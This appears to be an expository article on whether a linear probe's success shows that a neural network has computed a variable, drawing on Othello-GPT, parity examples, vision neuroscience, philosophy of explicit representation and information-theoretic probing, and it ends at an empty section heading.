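# Linear readability as evidence that a neural network has computed something

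## Probes and the question at issue

Linear readability is the degree to which a very simple classifier, called a linear probe, can predict some fact from the internal activity of a neural network. The probe receives only the numbers that the network holds partway through its processing. It can only multiply each number by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the totals. Researchers have used probes to look for parts of speech and sentiment in language models, and for the positions of pieces in models of board games. Many of them treat a probe's success as evidence that the network encodes the fact internally, but only if the probe is linear. Researchers disagree about whether linearity should matter this much, and much of the disagreement is about what a probe can do by itself.

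Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace probing to neuroscience, where researchers in the 2000s trained classifiers to tell from brain activity what a person was seeing. Several groups applied the technique to artificial networks in 2016.

### Layers and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody decides what the numbers in the middle layers should mean, so researchers use probes to investigate them.

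Most recent work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or moves in a game) and keeps one activation vector for each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, layer k does this:

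hₖ′ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = hₖ′ + MLPₖ(hₖ′)

Attn is attention, the step that moves information between positions. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network with one hidden layer that works on each position separately. The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

Since every layer adds to the stream, the vector after layer six is the embedding plus everything the first six layers wrote. Layer two's output is still there unless a later layer has cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. So we have no particular reason to expect a single number in the vector to represent a fact. The fact may instead lie along a direction that involves all the numbers, and a weighted sum is the simplest way to pick out a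 direction.

### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for a target variable, a researcher freezes the network and runs it on many inputs for which the right answer is known. The researcher pairs each input's activation vector at the chosen layer with the right answer, then trains the probe on these pairs. Training usually adjusts the probe's weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the right answer, averaged over the training pairs. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers because they take a reading at one place in the network without changing the network.

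A probe with enough weights can memorise its training pairs, so the score that matters is the one on inputs it wasn't trained on. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed a model of the board game Othello. They had 3.5 million games to train on, used the error on another 512 to decide when to stop, and measured accuracy on a further 1,000. Careful studies also fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights, and this baseline can be surprisingly strong. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random layers alone cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%.

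The two kinds of probe at the centre of the dispute look like this, for an activation vector h:

linear: softmax(Wh + c)

one hidden layer: softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + c₁) + c₂)

The Ws are tables of weights, the cs are constants, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, the linear probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), with one answer on each side. A probe with a hidden layer can compute intermediate quantities of its own and combine them, so its boundary can bend.

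Adding a hidden layer also makes the probe much bigger. To classify a board square as empty, black or white from a stream of 512 numbers, a linear probe needs 1,539 adjustable numbers, while a probe with 128 hidden units needs 66,051. Alain and Bengio note that fitting a linear probe by cross-entropy is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. With plenty of data, a poor score from a linear probe therefore reflects the activations rather than an unlucky training run. A poor score from a probe with a hidden layer could be due to either.

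Many researchers now report results from both linear and nonlinear probes. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, fitted a linear probe and a 128-unit probe at each of nine points along the residual stream of their transformers, using about 1.2 million pairs. Such results are harder to interpret when the two probes disagree.

### The network or the probe?

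Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. They then used a probe with a hidden layer to recover the board position from the network's activations. The network had never received a board, but the probe had been trained on many boards matched to activations. The question is whether the network or the probe worked out the position.

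In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how the probe, rather than the network, might have computed the state of the board. If the activations are only a compressed copy of the list of moves, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe could unpack the list, map it to the state of any square, and score just as high as if the network kept a board. Mitchell argues that a linear probe is too weak to do this.

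Testing on held-out games can expose a probe that has memorised its training pairs, but not one that has learned the rules of Othello, or a fair approximation to them, because that probe does as well on new games as on old ones. The untrained baseline helps more. Li and colleagues found that the hidden layer of a network with random weights gave the probe almost no advantage, so this probe could not work out the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. The trained network may still have done only part of the computation, with the probe doing the rest.

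### A two-bit example

An example with two bits reproduces the difficulty exactly. Let a and b each be −1 or +1, independently and with equal chances, and let the target be their product, y = ab. This function, called parity, is +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ. A network's activation vector might be R1 = (a, b) or R2 = (a, b, ab).

| a | b | y | R1 | R2 | Guess from R1: "+1 if a + b > 1" |
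|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1, +1) | +1, right |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | (+1, −1, −1) | −1, right |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, +1) | (−1, +1, −1) | −1, right |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, +1) | −1, wrong |

The two vectors each determine y completely, so they have the same mutual information with y, the full one bit. Mutual information measures how much uncertainty a signal removes for an observer with unlimited computation.

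R1 and R2 are very different for a linear probe. On R2, the probe can put all its weight on the third number and make no errors. On R1, it needs a score of the form ua + vb + c that is positive when the bits agree and negative when they differ. The scores for the two cases where the bits agree, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), sum to 2c, so c must be positive. The scores for the other two cases also sum to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions, so the best a linear probe can do is classify three of the four cases correctly, as the last column of the table shows.

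An ordinary linear probe would not even find that boundary. If the four cases are equally frequent, neither bit alone correlates with y, so the cross-entropy is lowest when every weight is zero and the probe gives each answer a probability of one half.

A hidden layer with two units is enough to change the result, because for these values

y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1.

When the bits agree, one of the two ReLU terms is 2 and the other is 0, which gives +1. When they differ, both are 0, which gives −1. A probe built this way reads y from R1 perfectly, including on held-out cases. But R1 is just the two bits, so a network that only copied its input forward would produce the same perfect score, and the probe would do all the comparing. Lists of Othello moves are roughly analogous to R1, since they determine the board position without showing it directly.

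### Four claims

A statement such as "the network has a model of y" can mean any of four things:

1. The activations determine y.
2. It is easy to read y from the activations.
3. The network did the work that made y easy to read.
4. The network uses y in producing its output.

The weakest of these claims is that the activations determine y. Many things satisfy it, including R1, R2, and the raw input. Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists speak of "decoding from the retina". The pattern on a retina may well determine which objects are in view, and a good enough decoder could identify them, but nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects.

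R2 differs from R1 in how easily y can be read from it, but this difference depends on the reader. A linear probe can get y from R2 but not from R1, while a probe with two hidden units does equally well on both. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of computer code that holds more information. Only the photograph is useful to a person who may have to run from the lion.

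A probe at a single layer cannot show whether the network computed a quantity, because that also depends on what the input contained. If the input was (a, b) and a later layer holds R2, the network has computed the product. If the input already contained ab as a third number, a network that merely passed it along ends up with the same R2 and the same perfect linear probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates the formation of a representation from its use, but its formal condition for formation is only that some linear readout has an expected error below a set tolerance. The network that passed ab along meets that condition, so "formation" in this sense means only that a linear readout can recover the quantity, whether or not the network computed it.

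Whether the network uses y depends on what the later layers do with it. If they give the third number of R2 a weight of zero, y is present and readable, and the network may have computed it, but it does not affect the output. Barez and colleagues warn of such leftovers from earlier processing, and the residual stream seems a likely place to find them, because it keeps whatever later layers do not remove. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a case that looks similar. A board-state probe and the model's move predictor took the same activations as input. When adversarial sequences made the model predict illegal moves, the probe's board stayed closer to the truth than the model's prediction did, so the link between the readable board and the chosen move was evidently weak.

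### The main positions

Researchers disagree about which of these claims a probe should test and what kind of reader it should represent. Defenders of linear probes argue that a linear probe is too simple to work out the answer, so its success shows that the network has already done so. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) makes the milder point that linear probes are attractive partly because they are hard to mistake for a network that solves the task itself. Other researchers argue from information theory that a probe is meant to estimate mutual information, so the most accurate probe is the best one and banning hidden layers only makes the estimate worse. A third group measures the information available to a reader with specified limits, called V-information, and treats the linear probe as one legitimate reader among many.

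Others judge readability by what the network's own later layers can extract. Ivanova and colleagues observe that most transformations between layers in language-processing networks are nonlinear, so a linear probe may be a poor stand-in for the next layer. Many researchers think that no probe, linear or nonlinear, can show that a network uses what it encodes. They say that showing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations during a run and check whether the output changes to match. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to find hypotheses for such experiments to test.

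## Linear readability as a sign of explicit encoding

Defenders of linear probes generally accept that a network can hold information without having done anything useful with it. They want a probe to test the narrower claim that the network has put the information into a form a simple reader can use directly. Information in that form is called explicit, as opposed to implicit information, which a reader must still work out. Philosophers and vision scientists were debating this distinction decades before researchers began probing transformers.

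### Explicit and implicit information

Marr (1982) defines a representation as a formal system for making certain kinds of information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. His main example is numerals. The decimal numeral 37 makes explicit that the number is three tens and seven ones, while the binary numeral 100101 makes explicit that it is 32 + 4 + 1. Both numerals determine the number completely, but they make different properties easy to see. Anyone can tell that one hundred is a power of ten from its decimal form, 100, but not from its binary form, 1100100. Sixty-four is obviously a power of two when written in binary as 1000000, whereas a reader who sees the decimal form has to remember that fact.

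Marr concludes that every representation makes some information explicit and leaves other information in the background, where it may be hard to recover. The choice of representation also affects what a person or machine can do next. For example, multiplication is fairly easy with decimal or binary numerals but very awkward with Roman ones. This example doesn't establish how easy information must be to access before it counts as explicit.

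Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, tried to settle what makes information explicit. As Steiner (2005) explains in *Mental Explicitness*, Kirsh began with words on a page, which most people take as the model of explicit information. A word has a definite place and a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when someone moves it, and is available to a reader of the language without further interpretation. Kirsh doubted that mental representations must share all these properties and gave the most weight to availability. On this view, information is explicit if the system can easily separate the symbol that carries it from other symbols, identify the symbol trivially, and read it in constant time, meaning in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the material.

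Kirsh gives the example of the expression "the fifth root of 3125". It refers to the number 5, but a reader has to do arithmetic to find that out, so it encodes 5 less explicitly than the numeral does. A reader who has memorised the powers of five can skip the arithmetic. Explicitness therefore comes in degrees and depends on both the reader and what is read, and a linear probe is one choice of reader.

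One critic objected that the constant-time test is far too strict. Longer sentences take longer to understand, so almost no English sentence would count as explicit, although most people would give a plain written statement as their first example. The critic also denied that the everyday distinction was as confused as Kirsh had claimed, and proposed definitions closer to ordinary use. Steiner objects that by defining explicitness through access, Kirsh and like-minded philosophers describe what the system can do, when the question was about the state that carries the information. Steiner adds that they blur the difference between information a system could access and information it is accessing now. Researchers who use probes face a version of this problem, because a probe shows that a reader could access a variable but doesn't show whether any part of the network does.

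An older view, which Steiner associates with the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, requires a distinct physical symbol for each explicit content. That would exclude much of what linear probes find, since a direction in the residual stream typically uses all the numbers in the vector, as does every other direction. Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, look for a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. Linear readability fits this compromise fairly well, because it requires a definite structure (a direction) and a probe's accuracy gives the degree of explicitness.

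### A list of moves and a board

Othello illustrates how these accounts apply. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. At the start, White has discs on d4 and e5, and Black has discs on e4 and d5. Suppose Black opens on f5, White replies on f6 and Black then plays e6. Nobody has played on e5, but the disc there has changed colour three times, from white to black, back to white and to black again.

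| Question | From the list "f5, f6, e6" | From a diagram of the board |
|---|---|---|
| What was the third move? | Read the third entry | No way to tell |
| What colour is the disc on e5? | Replay the game | Look at one square |
| Who has more discs? | Replay the game, then count | Count |

The diagram doesn't show which move came third, because the order e6, f6, f5 is also legal and leads to the same position. So the list contains more information than the diagram, even though the colour of e5 is easier to look up in the diagram.

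In Marr's terms, the list makes the order of play explicit and pushes the position into the background, and the diagram does the reverse. Kirsh's test leads to the same conclusion about e5, because looking at one square takes the same time however long the game has lasted, while replaying the list takes longer with every move. The two accounts could give different answers to the third question, about the number of discs. A diagram displays the discs, but a reader who counts them one at a time needs more steps on a fuller board, so by Kirsh's test the total is less explicit than the colour of any single square. In ordinary usage, which Kirsh's critic wanted to preserve, the whole list would presumably count as an explicit statement of the moves, even if it takes a minute to read, and the position as something that the list only implies.

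An Othello game cannot last more than 60 moves, so a program can replay any game within some fixed number of steps. Taken literally, the constant-time test would then make the board position explicit in the list of moves as well. Likewise, a transformer has a fixed number of layers and does a fixed amount of work at each token position for an input of a given length. The test is therefore useful only if it sets a small limit on the number of steps. Defenders of linear probes in effect set the smallest limit that still allows the reader to combine numbers, which is a single weighted sum followed by a comparison.

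### Tangled objects in the visual system

Neuroscientists arrived at that limit by thinking about what one neuron can do. To a first approximation, a neuron adds up its inputs, each weighted by the strength of a synapse, and fires if the total is high enough. DiCarlo and Cox (2007) built an account of vision on this approximation in *Untangling invariant object recognition*.

About a million retinal ganglion cells carry the eye's response to an image to the brain. If each cell's firing rate is one coordinate, every image is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. A face produces different images as it turns, moves or changes size, and the corresponding points form a curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call the object's manifold. To recognise the face, the brain has to tell points on its manifold from points on another face's manifold.

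This is easy if a flat boundary fits between the two surfaces, since one neuron with suitable synapses could then separate them. No such boundary exists in the retina. DiCarlo and Cox compare the two surfaces to sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never cross, so each image still determines which face produced it, but the folds of one lie among the folds of the other. They say that the retina contains the identity of the face implicitly, and that the main difficulty of everyday recognition is bad formatting rather than missing information. The two-bit example above is a small case of tangling, since the two points where the bits agree are at opposite corners of a square and the two where they differ are at the other corners.

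The problem with "decoding from the retina" is that the information there is tangled, so a decoder powerful enough to succeed must do the untangling that the visual cortex normally does. A decoder limited to a weighted sum and a threshold cannot untangle it. If such a decoder fails on the retina but succeeds at a later stage of the visual system, the processing in between must have reformatted the information.

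DiCarlo and Cox describe recordings they made with colleagues from about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the highest area in the main pathway for recognising objects. Simple linear classifiers could accurately identify an object's category from the firing rates within 300 milliseconds of the image's appearance, even when the object's position and size varied. Stronger, nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size that imitated V1, the first visual area of the cortex. This failure shows that the classifiers were too weak to recognise the objects on their own. Careful probing studies use an untrained network for the same purpose. Because the V1 population was simulated, however, the comparison is partly between real neurons and a model.

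An untangled encoding need not discard information. Real IT neurons respond less strongly when an object moves far enough, unlike the ideal neuron often described in textbooks, which responds to a single object regardless of its position, size or viewing angle. DiCarlo and Cox argue that this departure from the ideal is useful, because the population can then keep the manifolds flat and separate while preserving the information along each one. One weighted sum gives the identity of the face and another gives its pose. Many variables can therefore be explicit at once in the same neurons, provided there are enough dimensions, which makes Marr's trade-off much less severe than it is with numerals.

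DiCarlo and Cox also concede that recognition can be described either as a very complicated decision applied to the retina or as a series of transformations followed by a simple decision, and that the computational difference between these descriptions is largely one of terminology. Critics of linear probes could use this concession. DiCarlo and Cox prefer the second description because it matches the anatomy of the visual system and because one neuron could carry out the final decision in one step. If that is the justification, linear readability is the right standard only for a system whose parts use one another's output in roughly this way.

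### The same information in two areas

The comparison between IT and simulated V1 leaves some doubt about whether the two populations held the same amount of information. Another experiment directly measured the amount of information in each population it compared. Neuroscientists recorded from IT and from the perirhinal cortex, which receives input from IT, while macaques looked for target objects in sequences of other images. The task required them to combine what they saw with what they were looking for.

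The two areas held similar amounts of total information about the task, but a linear readout could recover whether the target was in view better from the perirhinal cortex than from IT. Task-relevant information arrived earlier in IT, as one would expect if it travels from there to the perirhinal cortex. A model that combined pairs of suitably matched IT neurons could reproduce the perirhinal responses.

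A version of this task with only two objects shows why it would defeat a linear reader. Let a be +1 or −1 according to which object is in view, and let b be +1 or −1 according to which one the monkey wants. The target is in view when a and b agree, so this is the parity problem again. A neuron that responds to a + b has an activity of 2 or −2 when there is a match and 0 when there is not. Its average activity is zero either way, so a weighted sum can't use it to detect a match, but its activity varies only across matches. If a later neuron squares the signal, matches give 4 and non-matches give 0, and a threshold can separate them. Real firing rates are noisy and never negative, but follow-up modelling was consistent with this explanation. Most of the information in IT about a match seemed to lie in differences of variance, and after a nonlinear step of this general kind, a linear decoder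 did as well as it had on the perirhinal recordings.

Later recordings complicate the contrast between IT and the perirhinal cortex. Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, had two rhesus monkeys search for objects that appeared at different positions and sizes and against different backgrounds. They found a linearly separable target match signal in IT, and this signal reflected the monkeys' mistakes. IT therefore already represents some match information explicitly, and the difference found in the earlier experiment is one of degree. The reformatting may be well under way before signals leave IT.

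This is probably the clearest biological evidence for treating linear readability as separate from total information. If the researchers had measured only total information, the two areas would have looked similar.

### From brains to artificial networks

Alain and Bengio applied the same approach to artificial networks in 2016. They fitted linear probes to successive layers of image classifiers and found that the categories became steadily easier to separate with depth. Later layers receive no new information about the image, so the improvement must come from reformatting, much as in the visual system. Alain and Bengio mainly wanted to know how well each layer served the network's own task. Later researchers used probes to look for variables that nobody had trained the network to report, which requires a stronger principle.

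Neel Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, states that principle: if a linear probe can find a feature (a variable that the network encodes), the model has already computed it. Like Mitchell, Nanda worries that a more powerful probe could compute the board on its own. Li and colleagues had found that linear probes failed to recover the Othello board, while probes with a hidden layer succeeded. Nanda's reasoning led to the correct guess that the successful probes were combining simpler features that the network stored linearly.

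Nanda offers the principle as part of a framework based on the assumptions that networks break their input down into features that can vary independently, and that they store each feature as a direction in activation space. Someone who rejects the framework can still agree that linear probes are weak, but has less reason to accept all the conclusions Nanda draws from their results.

As an invented example, suppose a researcher considers it equally likely that a network has worked out some variable y and that it merely holds the raw material for y. If a powerful nonlinear probe would succeed 99% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, its success would raise the probability that the network worked out y from 50% to only 55%. If a linear probe would succeed 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, its success would raise that probability to 90%, and its failure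 would lower it to 10%.

The 10% in this example reflects the belief that linear probes are too weak to finish computing the variable on their own. Researchers can check this by running the probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. The 90% reflects the belief that a network which has computed a variable will usually store it in linear form. Without this second belief, a successful linear probe would still be good evidence that the network computed the variable, but a failed one would be very little evidence that it didn't. The probe's weakness doesn't support the second belief, so defenders argue for it from the way networks read their own activations.

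### The argument from matrix multiplication

Nanda defends the second belief on the grounds that a network is a series of matrix multiplications "with some non-linearities stuck in convenient places".

After layer normalisation rescales the residual stream, each part of a transformer layer begins by multiplying it by one or more matrices. Attention uses three, two to help decide which positions to take information from and one to prepare that information. So wherever the network reads an activation vector, it starts by computing weighted sums of the vector's rescaled entries.

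Now suppose that a stream of just two numbers carries two features, x₁ and x₂, along the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8):

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂

If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, then h = (3.8, 2.4). Neither number in h equals either feature, but the weights (1, −0.75) give 3.8 − 1.8 = 2, which is x₁, and the weights (0, 1.25) give 3, which is x₂. Each set of weights works for all values of the two features because it cancels the other feature's direction. A single dot product (a weighted sum) is therefore enough to extract a linearly encoded variable.

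A matrix is a stack of such sets of weights, so one multiplication can extract many variables at once. It can also produce any weighted combination of them with no extra computation, and the network doesn't have to extract each variable separately first. For example, a neuron can compute x₁ − x₂ by using the difference between the two sets of weights, (1, −2), which gives the correct value, 3.8 − 4.8 = −1.

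A variable that is present only implicitly costs more. Take the two bits a and b again, and suppose that a later neuron should be active only when a and b agree and a third bit c is +1. If the stream contains the product y = ab, one ReLU unit does this:

ReLU(y + c − 1)

The result is 1 when y and c are both +1, and 0 otherwise. If the stream contains only a, b and c, no single unit can do it, for the same reason that no linear probe could read y from the two bits. Two units can, when a further layer adds their outputs:

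ReLU(a + b + c − 2) + ReLU(−a − b + c − 2)

The first is active when all three bits are +1, and the second when a and b are −1 and c is +1.

Suppose ten later computations each combine whether a and b agree with a different third bit. Without y in the stream, they take twenty units in total. If an earlier layer computes y once, using two units, and writes it to the stream, each of the ten computations takes one unit and the total is twelve. A network has a limited number of units and could use the other eight for something else, so training should tend to favour the shared, explicit version.

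With only one reader, however, computing y in advance and then using it takes three units, while folding the calculation into the reader takes two. So the argument gives a reason to expect linear encoding for variables that many later parts of the network use, but much less reason for a variable that only one part uses. It applies well to the squares of an Othello board, because the colour of one disc affects whether many different moves are legal.

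Two other limits apply even in favourable cases. First, a stream can have more features than dimensions. Two directions fit in a stream of two numbers, but with a third feature no set of weights could generally cancel both of the others, so each reading would contain some interference. Researchers call storing more features than there are dimensions superposition, and Nanda says that it makes the picture messier. Interference does little harm if few features are active at a time. Second, attention and hidden layers apply nonlinear steps after their weighted sums, so the network can use some encodings that no linear probe could read. The argument from matrix multiplication shows that linear encoding is convenient for the network, but training may still settle on something less convenient.

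### Does architecture force linear structure?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer architecture makes linear structure necessary. In their view, a transformer's components exchange information through linear interfaces, and any meaningful feature that passes through one must occupy a fixed set of directions. Another theory attributes linear structure to the task of predicting the next token and to the tendencies of gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights in training.

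They make four assumptions about the transformer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The matrices that carry content between positions in attention act linearly, as does the unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream into a score for every possible next token. Every position uses the same parameters. The token scores come directly from the unembedding step. Standard models such as GPT-2 and Llama broadly satisfy these assumptions. Saurez and colleagues show separately that layer normalisation turns one fixed direction into another, although it changes the strength of the signal from context to context.

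The theorem covers what they call communicable features. A feature f is communicable if it takes the same value in at least two different contexts and if some fixed weighting φ of the interface's outputs recovers it. For the unembedding matrix W_U, the second condition is

φ · W_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where h(c) is the activation vector and g turns the feature's value into a number. The derivation is short. Combine φ and W_U into one set of weights w, so that w · h(c) = g(f(c)). If two contexts share the same value of the feature, subtracting one equation from the other gives

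w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0.

The two activation vectors can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to w. In the example above, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 gave the vector (3.8, 2.4). Changing x₂ to −1 gives (1.4, −0.8). The weights (1, −0.75) give the difference between these vectors, (2.4, 3.2), a score of zero because x₁ has not changed. In any context, all the information about the feature that reaches the output lies along one direction.

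The mathematics is sound up to this point, but the theorem assumes most of what it is supposed to explain. Linear readability is part of the definition of a communicable feature, so the result is that linearly readable features have a linear structure. The theorem does not show that a network must make any particular feature communicable. For example, if a stream contains only two bits, their product does not meet the definition, so the theorem does not apply to it. The definition also needs a small repair because it allows g to give every value the same number. If φ consists entirely of zeros, every feature would qualify.

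A linear interface can also carry implicit information. The matrices in attention could copy a and b from one position to another without loss, and a later MLP could then compute whether they agree. So components that communicate through linear maps do not have to send variables in linear form. The need for linear form is strongest at the end of the network, where the scores for the next token are weighted sums of the final activations. In Othello-GPT, that would apply to the choice of the next move, but not necessarily to the colour of e5.

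Saurez and colleagues also make an argument that covers more features. A typical model has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only about 4,000 dimensions in its stream, so the tokens' directions cannot all be perpendicular. They propose that the model saves room by building each token's direction out of shared attributes, such as "mammal" or "European". Two tokens can share space without much interference if the model rarely has to represent both at once. This would explain why attributes that the model isn't required to output still appear as directions. However, the proof compares this arrangement only with the impossible one in which every token has its own perpendicular direction, so it doesn't rule out other arrangements.

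Their largest test checks a consequence they derive from the theorem, that wherever a subject such as France comes up, the activations should point in the direction that represents it. They gave models descriptions that avoided the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", and compared the activations with those for the names themselves. They did this for each attention head, one of the many units in each layer that move information between positions. In Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the name was closer to descriptions from its own class than to those from other classes in 91.5% of heads for countries and 86% for cartoon characters. They then sorted descriptions into classes using only the directions of the class names, with no training.

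| Task | Guessing | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (6 classes) | 17% | 84% | 25% |
| Countries (5) | 20% | 83% | 38% |
| Languages (6) | 17% | 89% | 88% |
| Emotions (6) | 17% | 52% | 17% |
| Companies (4) | 25% | 80% | 29% |

Each score comes from the single best attention head for that task, so the scores are inflated partly by luck. The results for Llama are still far above guessing, and they are good evidence that larger models keep many meanings in consistent directions. They are weaker evidence that architecture is the reason, because GPT-2 small satisfies the same assumptions but does no better than guessing on emotions. Yet GPT-2 small has some of the information. When Saurez and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the names of the emotions as continuations of the text, the right name was the most probable about half the time. The information therefore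 passes through the final linear interface, but the method did not find it in any single head using the emotion's name.

A smaller experiment tests the theory more directly. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. (For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1.) They replaced the usual linear output step with an MLP, and trained a linear probe on the same activations without letting the probe influence the network. In some runs, the MLP gave the right answer about 95% of the time and the linear probe about 20%. In others, the network arranged its embeddings in a circle, so that arithmetic became rotation, and the linear probe also succeeded.

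This gap could not have arisen with an ordinary linear output step, because that step would itself have been a linear probe with 95% accuracy. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the theory, in which networks put an answer into linear form when a later step requires it and otherwise may or may not do so. How to interpret the runs in which the probe failed also depends on what counts as part of the network. A defender of linear probes can say that the activations held only a partial result and that the MLP finished the division, as a score of 20% would suggest. But the MLP was part of the trained network, and a researcher who had used a similar MLP as a probe would have recovered the answer from the activations almost every time.

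## Nonlinear probes and mutual information

As a measure of how much information the activations in the division experiment contain about the answer, the linear probe's result is a gross underestimate. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues more generally that a probe is a tool for estimating mutual information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. But the paper also shows that, under mild conditions, a network's activations have the same mutual information with the property being probed as its raw input does.

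### Entropy and mutual information

Let T be the target variable, R the activation vector and S the network's input. The entropy of T measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks at R:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible values t, and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because heads is a fairly safe guess.

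The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows R. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

In the two-bit example, the target y = ab is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so H(y) = 1 bit. The vector R1 = (a, b) has four possible values, each of which determines y, so H(y | R1) = 0 and I(y; R1) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The same calculation gives 1 bit for R2 = (a, b, ab). Knowing a alone leaves y equally likely to be +1 or −1, so I(y; a) = 1 − 1 = 0.

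Conditional entropy is calculated from the exact probability of every t given every r, so it does not reflect the computation a reader would need to make the comparison that R1 requires.

### Processing cannot add information

Suppose that a later stage computes Z from R by some fixed rule, Z = f(R). Then

I(T; R) = I(T; R, Z) = I(T; Z) + I(T; R | Z) ≥ I(T; Z).

The first step holds because Z adds no information once R is known. The second step splits the total information into the part Z provides and the part R adds, and the part R adds cannot be negative. This result is the data-processing inequality. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a 2026 textbook, states it for any deterministic encoder, and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies it across a model's successive layers to information about which features belong to which object.

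Computing the product ab and adding it to R1 therefore creates no information about y, because anyone with a and b could already calculate the product. Dropping b removes the entire bit of information about y. If f is one-to-one, R can be recovered from Z, so the inequality applies in both directions and the two quantities are equal.

### A probe's loss as a lower bound

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(t | r) for a real network, so nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly. A probe supplies approximate probabilities q(t | r). Its cross-entropy H_q(T | R), the loss that training tries to lower, is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over cases. Pimentel and colleagues multiply and divide by p(t | r) inside the logarithm and obtain

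H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here averaged over activation vectors. It is the number of extra bits of loss that come from using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are right. Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives

I(T; R) = H(T) − H_q(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

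If a probe on R1 always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy is −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, so R1 has at least 0.85 bits of information about y. The best linear probe gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the lower bound it provides is zero. The better a probe with two hidden units is trained, the closer it can bring the bound to 1 bit.

Apart from sampling error, the bound never exceeds the true mutual information, so the highest value that any probe achieves is the closest estimate. This is the whole argument for strong probes, and it is correct if the researcher wants to measure mutual information. Some researchers worry that a complex probe may have "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues use the argument to answer them, holding that learning the task from the activations is the same as finding the information in the activations.

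### The same information at every layer

Pimentel and colleagues then consider BERT, an early transformer language model that produces a vector for each word from the whole sentence. They assume that no two sentences ever give the same vectors. In that case a function exists that turns the vectors back into the sentence, and the data-processing inequality applies twice:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

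The vectors are computed from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about T than it does. Because the function is invertible, they cannot contain less either, so I(T; R) = I(T; S). The proof assumes only that BERT is one-to-one, so the same equality holds for any target variable at every layer that keeps sentences distinct. It also holds for an untrained network whose random weights keep sentences distinct.

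A perfect probe would therefore reveal only how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a property of language, not of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and they doubt that searching for syntax in such vectors makes sense as they define the task.

### Reading the board from the moves

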